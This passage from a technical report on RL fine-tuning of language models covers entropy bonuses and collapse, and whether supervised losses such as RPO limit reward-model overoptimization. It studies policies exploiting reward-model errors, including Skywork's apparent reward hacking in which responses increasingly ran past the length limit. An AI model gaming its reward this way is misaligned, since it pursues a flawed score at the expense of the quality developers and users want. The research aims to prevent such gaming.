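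Response length makes the problem worse. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, and the program averages both the reward-driven loss and the entropy over the response's tokens. Multiplying both by the number of tokens doesn't change their balance, so the bonus counts as $\lambda_{\text{ent}}$ times the sum of the token entropies. With $\lambda_{\text{ent}}=0.005$ and 500 tokens, an entropy of 0.17 nats per token is worth 0.43 of a correct answer. Choosing uniformly among 100,000 tokens gives 11.5 nats per token, worth about 29 correct answers.

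An entropy bonus can make a model's output nearly random. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy coefficient of 0.005, and its entropy had exploded by step 40. On a competition problem, the model's distribution over the first token was nearly uniform, and it wrote strings of meaningless tokens with high entropy at almost every position. Before training, only a few positions had high entropy, often at words such as "Then" that set the direction of the reasoning. With a coefficient of 0.001, entropy did not explode.

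Jiang and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty spreads through the response. One odd token makes the next prediction less certain, which makes another odd token more likely. Training probably creates a second feedback loop, because once every response is wrong, the entropy bonus is the only term left in the update.

They contrast this with the robot simulations where the bonus worked, in which an action has three to six dimensions and an episode lasts at most about a thousand steps. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by analyzing the gradient, finding that the misdirected pressure grows with response length times vocabulary size. In its experiments, a coefficient of 0.05 drove the policy toward the uniform distribution. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) argues theoretically that the bonus can fail to improve performance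 when there are very many possible responses and few good ones.

### Entropy collapse and the fitted relation to performance

The problem that the bonus should solve is real. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy fell sharply early in training whenever nothing intervened to maintain it, and that performance leveled off as it ran out. According to Ericsson's summary of the paper (2025), they trained 11 models from four families with no KL penalty. About 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 steps, a twelfth of the training. They fitted the curve

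$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

where $R$ is the score on held-out problems, $H$ is the policy's entropy, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and data. With $a=20$ and $b=70$, for example, a policy scores 34 at an entropy of 0.6 and 46 at 0.2. It can never score more than 50, because entropy can't fall below zero. Ericsson reports that a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted scores over the next 200 with an error of about one point.

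To explain the fall, Cui and colleagues derived how one policy-gradient step changes entropy. At a single position, with step size $\eta$ and independent logits, the expected change is approximately

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big(\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),\ \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\big).$$

If two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the likely one earns a reward of 1 and the other 0, their advantages are 0.1 and −0.9, the covariance is 0.036, and entropy falls by $0.036\eta$. If only the unlikely token earns the reward, entropy rises by the same amount. A pretrained model is usually right when it is confident, so the first case is more common. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training.

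The covariance account predicts the direction of entropy change correctly in simple cases, but its accuracy is disputed. Cui and colleagues report that the covariance matched the measured changes in entropy exactly. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, tested the estimate during GRPO on three models and found almost no correlation with the true changes (at most 0.05). They attribute this to the assumption that entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch. Their own formula, which also includes the effect of clipping, had correlations of about 0.4. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also reports changes in entropy that the covariance account fails to predict because they depend on clipping.

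Entropy may fall even when the reward carries no information. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy that repeatedly trains on its own samples with the same reward for every response. The average update is zero, but each update contains sampling noise. If a policy starts with two equally likely answers, noise may shift their probabilities to 60% and 40%, which lowers entropy from 0.693 to 0.673 whichever answer gains. The paper proves that expected entropy falls under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, even when every response has a reward of −1. Some loss of entropy is therefore a by-product of repeated sampling and is not evidence of what the policy has learned.

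The fitted curve describes training without entropy control and doesn't set a limit on training with it. A policy can improve without losing entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once without a bonus and once with a bonus that adjusted itself to hold entropy near its starting value. With the bonus, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of the run without it, which had leveled off early.

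Jin and colleagues also measured the rank correlation (from −1 to 1) between entropy and performance. Average accuracy is the share of 64 attempts that succeed, and Pass@64 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 64 attempts.

| Benchmark | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
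| Minerva Math | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

On four of the five mathematics tests, entropy correlates more strongly with solving a problem at least once than with average accuracy. The correlation for programming is strongly negative, but both quantities may just have changed during training, so it doesn't show that low entropy helps.

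A later comparison gives even less reason to treat entropy as a target. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the GTPO method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 3- and 7-billion-parameter models solved 61.0% and 71.0% of MATH500. The best 7-billion-parameter score was 77.2%, but the methods' accuracy ranking did not match their entropy ranking.

### Setting the coefficient

Cui and colleagues tried an ordinary entropy loss before proposing their own methods. This report relies on secondhand accounts of their full results. Ericsson calls the loss ineffective, and Jiang and colleagues say that a small coefficient had little effect while a large one made entropy explode.

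The same coefficient can be too weak on one dataset and too strong on another. In *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning models, a 3-billion-parameter model's entropy fell despite the bonus when it trained on mathematics alone, but grew out of control when it trained on mathematics and code with the same coefficient. In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025), Zhang, Yuan and colleagues also found a fixed coefficient unstable across tasks and models. They showed that entropy before training varies with the base model, the dataset and the sampling temperature, so a sensible entropy target for one run may be far too high for another.

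Skywork's solution was to set a target entropy and let the program adjust the coefficient. The coefficient $c$ starts at zero. After each step, the program adds 0.005 to $c$ if entropy is below the target of 0.2 and subtracts 0.005 if it is above. The bonus applies only while entropy is at or below the target:

$$\alpha_k=c_k\,\mathbf{1}[H\le0.2].$$

If entropy stays at 0.15 for three steps, the coefficient rises to 0.015. When entropy passes 0.2, the bonus switches off immediately. Jiang and colleagues' model broke down at a constant coefficient of 0.005, which is only one increment under this rule, so switching the bonus off probably makes the larger values tolerable. However, the two programs used different models and may scale their losses differently.

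The rule as printed can make $c$ negative. If entropy starts above the target and takes 60 steps to fall to it, $c$ will have reached −0.3, and the "bonus" would penalize entropy for the next 60 steps. The report requires the coefficient to be nonnegative, so Skywork's code presumably stops it at zero. Other implementations of the formula should also stop it at zero, and should set an upper limit as well.

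Jin and colleagues used the same rule but set the target to the model's entropy on 1,000 training prompts, measured before reinforcement learning began, so the developer doesn't have to guess a value. The model's entropy still fell sharply at first, because this kind of controller reacts to collapse and doesn't prevent the first drop. Entropy then climbed back and fluctuated around the target.

### Restricting the bonus to selected tokens

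An adjustable coefficient changes how strong the bonus is, but the bonus can still reward nonsense. Jiang and colleagues changed where it applies. Their method, SIREN, works in three steps:

1. At each position, it keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, rescales them to sum to one, and computes entropy within that set. Moving probability to the 100,000 unlikely tokens then earns nothing.
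2. It keeps only the positions with the highest entropy in each response, where the policy is actually making a choice.
3. It penalizes the squared difference between the average entropy at those positions and its value at the start of training. The penalty pulls entropy back down when it gets too high, which an ordinary bonus never does.

The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. "Majority vote" takes the most common answer from 8 or 32 attempts, and the last column shows the average accuracy of single attempts. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov are Cui and colleagues' methods.

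| Training | Majority vote | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.9 | 21.3 |
| No bonus | 48.7 | 44.2 |
| Ordinary bonus | 49.2 | 44.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 48.2 | 43.0 |
| KL-Cov | 49.5 | 44.5 |
| SIREN | 54.6 | 46.1 |

The ordinary bonus made almost no difference. SIREN beat it by 5.4 points in majority votes, but about 3.3 of those points come from the two 30-question AIME tests, where SIREN got three more questions right on one and two more on the other. The 1.6-point gain on single attempts is based on many more samples, so it is a better guide to the size of the benefit.

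Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, weight positions instead of discarding them. The weight is higher where entropy is high and the two leading tokens are close in probability. PAEC adds a penalty that applies only when the weighted entropy falls below a set fraction of its initial value. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and again averaged scores over five mathematics tests. PAEC scored 41.6 by majority vote, against 35.5 for GRPO and 38.7 for the adaptive coefficient of Zhang, Yuan and colleagues. Single-attempt scores were much closer, at 32.7 for PAEC, 30.3 for GRPO and 32.4 for the adaptive coefficient. PAEC's majority-vote score fell to 38.8 without the penalty and to 38.3 without the position weights, so both parts seem to matter.

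In both experiments, the selective bonus improved majority-vote accuracy more than single-attempt accuracy. Majority voting works better when wrong answers differ from one another, so majority-vote accuracy can rise without the policy's individual answers becoming much more accurate.

*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* describes a third variant, AEnt, which combines a reduced token set with an automatically adjusted coefficient. Other methods give high-entropy tokens a larger advantage instead of adding a loss term. Hao and colleagues found that two of these methods sped up entropy collapse once entropy had begun to fall, because updates at uncertain positions change entropy the most in either direction.

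### Substitutes that add no loss term

The most common substitute for an entropy bonus is a higher upper clipping bound. Under PPO's usual bound of 20%, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 within one batch, while a token at 0.9 is not limited by its bound of 1.08 because probabilities can't exceed 1. The bound therefore mainly restrains rare tokens that have just proved useful, and reinforcing those tokens raises entropy. Raising the bound to 28% lets the rare token reach 0.0128.

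In Jin and colleagues' experiments, this change alone prevented collapse and increased entropy. Loosening the lower bound, which limits how far the probability of a token with a negative advantage can fall, had the opposite effect, and setting it to 28% produced their most severe collapse. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms both effects by removing each bound in turn. Clipping has no effect if the program makes only one update per batch, because the policy then still matches the version that produced the samples.

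A higher bound preserves entropy more reliably than it improves scores. The Magistral team preferred it to a bonus because it behaved well on both of their datasets. In results that Cui and colleagues published in the documentation of the training library verl (*Recipe*, 2025), the higher bound raised the average over seven mathematics tests only from 38.6 to 38.8 for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 45.8 to 47.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model.

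Their own two methods did better in the same comparison. Clip-Cov blocks updates on a small share of the tokens with the highest covariance, and it scored 40.4 and 50.3. KL-Cov applies a KL penalty only to such tokens, and it scored 40.6 and 52.2. Jiang and colleagues found no such advantage for either method. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter run with Clip-Cov broke down after 3,600 steps. Its accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps while its responses grew to the maximum length. Most updates at that stage contained no useful reward signal and no tokens for Clip-Cov to block.

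Other substitutes change the weight of each sample. Hao and colleagues found that training only on correct responses made entropy collapse quickly, while training only on incorrect ones kept it high. Jin and colleagues therefore adjust the weight of tokens with positive advantages. *EntroPIC* (2025) describes a controller that adjusts the weights of positive and negative samples to hold entropy steady.

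The simplest way to preserve entropy may be to raise the sampling temperature, which makes the training samples more varied. Skywork compared temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0, both with entropy control on. At 0.6, entropy started very low or fell close to zero within about 100 steps, and the model learned more slowly. Making fewer updates per batch also helps. Jin and colleagues found that going from one update to four made entropy fall faster and raised the training reward, but improved average accuracy on mathematics tests by less than one point.

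### Learning, diversity and reward exploitation

People recommend entropy bonuses for three reasons, and the evidence differs for each.

The evidence that an entropy bonus improves learning is mixed. An ordinary bonus with a fixed coefficient has achieved little, while adaptive and selective versions have raised single-attempt accuracy by one to a few points. Most of these gains were reported in the papers that proposed the methods, on Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. All of them come from training with verifiable rewards, mainly in mathematics, where a rare correct answer is valuable because the checker will mark it correct. In RLHF, a reward model gives almost every response a different score, so groups of responses with identical rewards are uncommon and a bonus is less necessary to keep the policy learning.

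The case for diversity is stronger. Jin and colleagues found that a policy's entropy and the diversity of its responses fell together. They also compared fixed coefficients of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002. Higher coefficients made the policy less overconfident, and its probabilities better separated correct answers from incorrect ones. This experiment changed the coefficient directly, so it is better evidence than a correlation. But some of the added entropy may only reflect choices of wording, such as "so" or "therefore". For an assistant, the useful kind of diversity might be a range of viewpoints or story plots, which mathematics tests don't measure.

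There is little reason to expect an entropy bonus to guard against reward exploitation. The bonus depends only on the policy's probabilities, so it is the same whether a high reward is deserved or comes from an error in the reward model. As the earlier comparison with the KL penalty showed, the best policy under an entropy bonus can still favor an overrated response that the reference model would rarely write. Exploration may even help the policy find the reward model's errors sooner. Sampling unlikely tokens also produces text unlike the responses people compared to train the reward model, and the reward model is least reliable on such text.

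In the few relevant experiments, policies appeared to exploit the reward despite an entropy bonus. Çağatan and Akgün replaced the KL penalty in RLHF with an entropy bonus, using a learned reward, and found that it did not prevent overoptimization. Skywork ran an experiment with a verifiable reward and an adaptive entropy bonus active throughout. Responses that ran past the length limit normally counted as wrong, but in this experiment Skywork excluded them from the update. Accuracy among completed responses rose, but more and more responses ran past the limit and overall accuracy fell, which Skywork describes as apparent reward hacking. Skywork had no matching run without the bonus, so the result shows only that exploitation can occur alongside it.

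### Tuning the bonus

A developer should start with a run that has no bonus and record the following on a fixed set of prompts:

- average token entropy, over the whole vocabulary and over the tokens that make up the top 95% of probability;
- the share of groups in which every response earns the same reward;
- response length, and the share of responses that reach the limit;
- held-out accuracy on single attempts and over many attempts, or human ratings if the reward is a learned model;
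- the number of different approaches in a sample of responses to the same prompt.

Comparing the two entropy figures takes little compute and can catch the main failure. If entropy over the whole vocabulary rises while entropy within the top 95% stays level, probability is moving to unlikely tokens.

| What the records show | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy falls, while single-attempt accuracy and success over many attempts both rise | The policy is becoming more certain of good answers | Leave the bonus out |
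| Entropy nears zero, most groups have identical rewards, and accuracy stalls well below a good level | Collapse, or a coefficient that is too low | Raise the temperature or the upper clipping bound, then the coefficient |
| Entropy keeps climbing, stray symbols or broken words appear, responses reach the length limit, and reward falls | The coefficient is too high | Return to an earlier checkpoint and reduce the coefficient several times over |
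| Entropy is steady, but accuracy moves up and down without improving | The added variation isn't useful | Remove the bonus or restrict it to selected tokens |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical experience with reinforcement learning, describes two of these patterns. One set of runs had plenty of entropy but erratic accuracy, while others had low entropy and real improvement. It recommends interpreting entropy together with validation results.

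If the first run collapses, it makes sense to try adjusting the temperature and the clipping bound before adding an entropy bonus. A developer who still needs a bonus can test fixed coefficients of 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001 at the response length of the full run. All three are below the value that broke Jiang and colleagues' model. An adaptive coefficient is better when the data will change during training. Its target can start at or below the entropy measured before training, and the coefficient can be kept between zero and about 0.001 until a pilot shows that a higher value is safe.

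With a learned reward, the developer should keep the KL penalty, which already rewards entropy, and normally leave the bonus out. If the outputs are still too similar, a selective bonus is safer than a uniform one, and human raters should compare the results.

A short pilot can reveal an explosion like the one at step 40, but not a failure like the one at step 3,600, so the records need to continue through the full run. The program should save checkpoints often and stop automatically when entropy rises well above its starting value. Once every response has become nonsense, lowering the coefficient is unlikely to restore the policy, because none of its samples earns a reward that could guide it back.

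## Whether supervised terms reduce reward overoptimization

A supervised loss is more likely than an entropy bonus to protect against errors in the reward, because people or a stronger model wrote or chose its targets. Testing whether it helps requires tracking gold reward during training, which few experiments do.

### Gold reward over a training run

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as their gold standard. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, and scored the policy's responses with both the proxy and the gold-standard model.

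The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence of the policy from its starting point, the gain in gold reward followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(c_1-c_2\ln d),$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{c_1/c_2-1}$, where the gain is $c_2d$. With $c_1=0.5$ and $c_2=0.2$, for example, the gain peaks at 0.90 when the KL divergence is 20, and the policy is back at its starting quality at a divergence of 148. The second figure is always about 7.4 times the first. The formula fails very near the start, where its slope is infinite.

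Larger proxies had about the same $c_1$ but a smaller $c_2$, so gold reward peaked later and higher. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty and found that gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty coefficient. The penalty acted like early stopping because it made a run level off at a smaller divergence, while a run without it had the same gold reward at that divergence and then kept moving. At a given divergence, the penalty also raised proxy reward without measurably raising gold reward, which widened the gap between the two. The researchers therefore left the penalty out of all their other runs. They warn that the result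 could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings.

Given this result, a supervised term is worth adding only if it raises the highest gold reward that the policy reaches. A term that only makes the policy change more slowly can improve the look of a gold reward plot, but stopping training earlier would achieve as much. Comparing runs at equal KL divergence would not show whether a term meets this standard because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. Imitation probably causes some such changes.

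The September 2026 version of *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives a theoretical limit on the peak. In its model, the gold rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A fraction $p$ of the responses is relevant to any one prompt, and the policy learns about rewards only from $M$ comparisons. If its average KL divergence from the starting policy is at most $K$, its gain in gold reward is at most

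$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

With $p=0.01$ and 300,000 comparisons, the number of comparisons becomes the tighter limit on the gain once $K$ passes 8.7, and the gain can't exceed $4.2\sigma$. Ten times as many comparisons would raise that ceiling only to $4.7\sigma$. A developer should therefore allow more divergence as the data grows, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

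The limit holds however the developer uses the comparisons. A supervised loss on the preferred responses in the same data can bring the policy closer to the limit but not past it. Demonstrations from another source add information that the model leaves out, so the limit doesn't apply when training includes them.

In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, peak gold reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fitted about as well. These experiments selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so they don't show where a PPO run would peak.

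### Deriving a supervised loss from the worst case

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed argument for imitation. A finite set of comparisons fits many reward models about equally well, and those models give different scores to responses unlike the ones people compared. A policy that maximizes the best-fitting model's score will favor responses that model overrates. The paper instead optimizes the policy against the least favorable reward model that still fits the data reasonably well. This applies pessimism, the principle that keeps an offline agent near logged actions.

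The derivation has four steps.

1. Write down the worst-case objective:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_r\ \Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+L_D(r)\Big\}.$$

Here $y$ comes from the policy, $y_0$ comes from a baseline chosen by the developer, and $L_D(r)$ is the ordinary loss for fitting a reward model to comparisons. Minimizing over $r$ gives a reward model that scores the policy's responses low relative to the baseline's without fitting the comparisons too badly, and $\eta$ sets the balance between the two. The objective needs the baseline's score because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Without it, subtracting ever larger constants from every score would lower the objective without limit.

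2. Exchange the maximum and the minimum, which is legitimate under certain conditions on the set of reward models. For a given reward model, the best policy is then the familiar KL-penalized optimum, $\pi_r(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z_r(x)$, where $Z_r(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The average reward minus the KL penalty comes to $\beta\ln Z_r(x)$ under this policy.

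3. Solve that formula for the reward, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z_r(x)$. For the baseline's response, the terms in the objective become

$$-r(x,y_0)+\beta\ln Z_r(x)=-\beta\ln\pi_r(y_0\mid x)+\beta\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0\mid x).$$

The last term is the same for every policy and drops out. The term that remains is a supervised loss on the baseline's responses.

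4. Make the same substitution in $L_D$. Since that loss contains only differences between two responses to one prompt, $Z_r$ cancels, and the result is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

The complete loss is

$$L(\theta)=\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[-\ln\sigma\Big(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big].$$

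Liu and colleagues call this Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). They use the preferred responses in the comparison data as the baseline, so $y_0$ is $y_w$. They explain that raising $\beta$ in DPO can't replace the supervised loss because $\beta$ only changes how strongly each comparison counts, whereas the supervised loss changes the direction of the gradient.

### Three responses and one comparison

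A small example from the same paper shows the problem that the added term solves. One prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contains a single comparison, in which someone preferred A to B. C is the worst response, but nobody has compared it with the others.

| | A | B | C | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Reference policy | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
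| A policy that minimizes the preference loss | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The policy that minimizes both losses | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

A and B are equally likely under the reference policy, so the preference loss simplifies to $\ln\big(1+(\pi(B)/\pi(A))^\beta\big)$. This loss is zero when B has no probability, however the rest is divided between A and C. A policy that splits its probability equally between A and C therefore minimizes the loss, even though it is worse than the policy before training. Its implied reward is $\beta\ln5$, or $1.6\beta$, for C but only $0.1\beta$ for A, so an unseen response in effect has a higher reward than the one people preferred. The supervised loss, $-\ln\pi(A)$, is smallest when A has all the probability, so adding it with any positive weight rules this solution out.

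The preference loss doesn't force the bad solution, since the policy in the last row minimizes it too. Pessimism avoids unknown responses whether they are good or bad, so the supervised term would rule out C even if C were excellent. If C's gold reward were 2, the policy with half its probability on C would average 1.5, while the policy that imitates A would still average 1.

### The bound and its assumptions

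Liu and colleagues compare the learned policy with any target policy that the data covers. For a reward model $r$, let $e_r$ be the amount by which $r$ understates the gold-reward lead of one response over another. The coverage coefficient is

$$C=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_r\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{target, baseline}}[e_r]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[e_r^2]}}\right\}.$$

The numerator is computed from comparisons between the target policy's responses and the baseline's, and the denominator from the pairs in the dataset. If a reward model has a typical error of 0.1 on the dataset but understates the target's lead over the baseline by 0.5 on average, $C$ is at least 5. The proof requires $C$ to be finite, but it doesn't require the data to cover poor responses. This is useful because a policy that exploits its reward tends to find poor responses that nobody compared.

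With $N$ comparisons and gold rewards between 0 and $R$, the target's average gold reward exceeds the learned policy's by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^R)^2(C^2+1)\,\iota+4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{target}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{4\sqrt N}$$

with high probability, where $\iota$ grows with the complexity of the set of reward models. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The constants are large, however. Take 60,000 comparisons, $C=2$ and $\iota=3$, which is optimistic for a neural network, and ignore the KL term. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.52. If they range from 0 to 5, it is about 840, although no policy could lose more than 5. A range of 5 only means that people prefer the best response to the worst 99% of the time, so for realistic data the theorem explains why imitation should help without guaranteeing any particular quality.

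The proof sets both $\eta$ and $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so the weight of the supervised loss, $\eta\beta$, shrinks as $1/N$. In this theory, the supervised loss compensates for missing comparisons and matters less as the data grows.

The proof also assumes that people's choices follow the gold reward, apart from random noise. It therefore covers errors from too little data, but not consistent mistakes by labelers. If labelers favor long answers for no good reason, the preferred responses will be long, and a loss that imitates them will strengthen the bias.

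### Results with 7-billion-parameter models

Liu and colleagues tested the loss by repeating the training of two public chat models, one based on Mistral 7B and the other on Gemma 7B, with and without the supervised term. They set $\eta$ to 0.005 and changed nothing else. GPT-4 judged the responses.

| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head win rate | 44.0% | 56.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
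| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

Every comparison favors the supervised term, but the differences are small. The head-to-head results use 150 prompts per model, which gives a standard error of about four points, so neither result is clearly distinguishable from a tie. The comparison also lacks a DPO run stopped at its best checkpoint, so a gain from the supervised term could be the same kind that early stopping provides.

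Their direct evidence on overoptimization is the log-probability of the preferred responses, which falls steadily during DPO training but much less with the supervised term. They treat the fall as a consequence of overoptimization. But the supervised loss is the negative of this log-probability, so adding it should keep the log-probability higher whether or not the responses improved.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

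Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give further reason to doubt that measure. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones, and the models' win rates served as the gold reward.

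All three methods overoptimized. As the constraint loosened, win rates rose and then fell, closely following the curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to PPO runs. With a loose constraint, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best after a quarter of an epoch. IPO and the larger models overoptimized less. Correcting the objective for length did not prevent overoptimization, so length was not the only flaw that the policies exploited.

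The log-probability of preferred responses also fell in these runs, but this need not mean that training damaged the policy. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before preference training, so those responses resemble the reference model's own samples. The average of $\ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the reference model's samples is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is negative for any policy that has changed. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates improved during the first part of the fall and got worse only later. Some loss of probability was necessary for improvement, so a supervised term strong enough to prevent the loss could also prevent the improvement.

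Their explanation for the later decline agrees with the three-response example. Comparisons cover a tiny share of possible responses, so many policies minimize the loss equally well, and some of them give high probability to responses outside the data. Contradictory labels have the same effect. If one person prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, the DPO loss reaches its minimum when A and B each have half the probability, but also when the third response, C, has all of it. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred response from each comparison would leave only the even split between A and B.

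They also trained a small network in an artificial setting with a single comparison, first on the preferred sequence with supervised learning and then with preference training. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair. Supervised training beforehand therefore did not prevent this shift, which is an argument for keeping the supervised loss during preference training, though they did not test that.

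Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes adding a supervised term to DPO, a log-likelihood loss on the preferred responses with a weight of 0.2. The loss was meant to stabilize training, preserve the format of responses and keep the preferred ones from becoming less likely. This shows that the combination is practical in very large models, but meeting those aims doesn't establish that gold reward was higher.

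### How far the argument extends to PPO

In DPO, the policy itself defines the reward model, so a supervised loss on the policy also corrects the reward. PPO usually trains against a reward model that is already fitted and frozen, so a supervised loss can't change the model's scores and can only counteract their effect on the policy. The derivation also uses the exact optimal policy for each reward model, which a PPO policy partway through training has not reached.

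The supervised loss can still help, as a variation on the example shows. Suppose the frozen reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a score of 2, although its gold reward is 0. The KL penalty and the supervised loss both have a weight of 0.5. The table gives the policy that exactly maximizes each objective.

| Objective | A | B | C | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
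| Reward and KL penalty | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| The same, with imitation of A | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| The same, with imitation of B | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

In this case no KL coefficient can raise gold reward above 0.68, because gold reward starts to fall as soon as the policy moves toward responses the reward model prefers. Imitating A does raise it, because the demonstration contains information that the reward model lacks, so here the supervised loss achieves something that early stopping can't. Imitating B, a mediocre response, recovers little of the lost gold reward. Even with a good demonstration, the policy produces the overrated response a quarter of the time.

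The example depends on having a demonstration for this prompt or a very similar one. Pretraining text contains no such response, and the proof does not imply that a loss on that text would indirectly improve the choice among A, B and C. Liu and colleagues also distinguish their term, which covers responses in the preference data, from a PTX loss on pretraining data.

### InstructGPT's KL penalty with the pretraining mix on

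InstructGPT provides some evidence that a pretraining loss does not replace the KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues kept the pretraining loss on and varied the KL coefficient. Human ratings were poor at coefficients of 0 and 2, and best near 0.01 to 0.02.

The poor result at 2 is unsurprising for such a strong penalty. The result at 0 may have occurred because the policy exploited the reward model, lost entropy without the entropy bonus inside the KL penalty, or trained for too long. If the penalty mainly acts like early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found, an earlier checkpoint from the run without it might have earned equally good ratings. The sweep doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

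The result is still a useful warning. The ratings came from people rather than from a model standing in for human judgment. A developer who drops the KL penalty because a pretraining loss "already regularizes" the policy would repeat the setting that people rated poorly.

### Demonstrations as a target for the reward

Demonstrations can also limit reward exploitation without a supervised loss. In *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024) train the policy to match the reward that the demonstration for the same prompt receives, rather than to maximize reward. Scoring far above the demonstration therefore counts as an error, as does scoring below it.

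In the earlier example, the reward model adds 0.01 per word. A complete 100-word demonstration has a proxy reward of 3.0, which is the target. The 20-word answer scores 1.2 and misses the target by 1.8, and the repetitive 300-word answer scores 4.5 and misses it by 1.5. The policy therefore does best with the 100-word answer, even though the reward model scores the 300-word answer highest. But a worse answer can also match the target exactly, since a 200-word answer with a gold reward of only 1.0 has the same proxy reward of 3.0. The target also removes any incentive to outscore the demonstrator.

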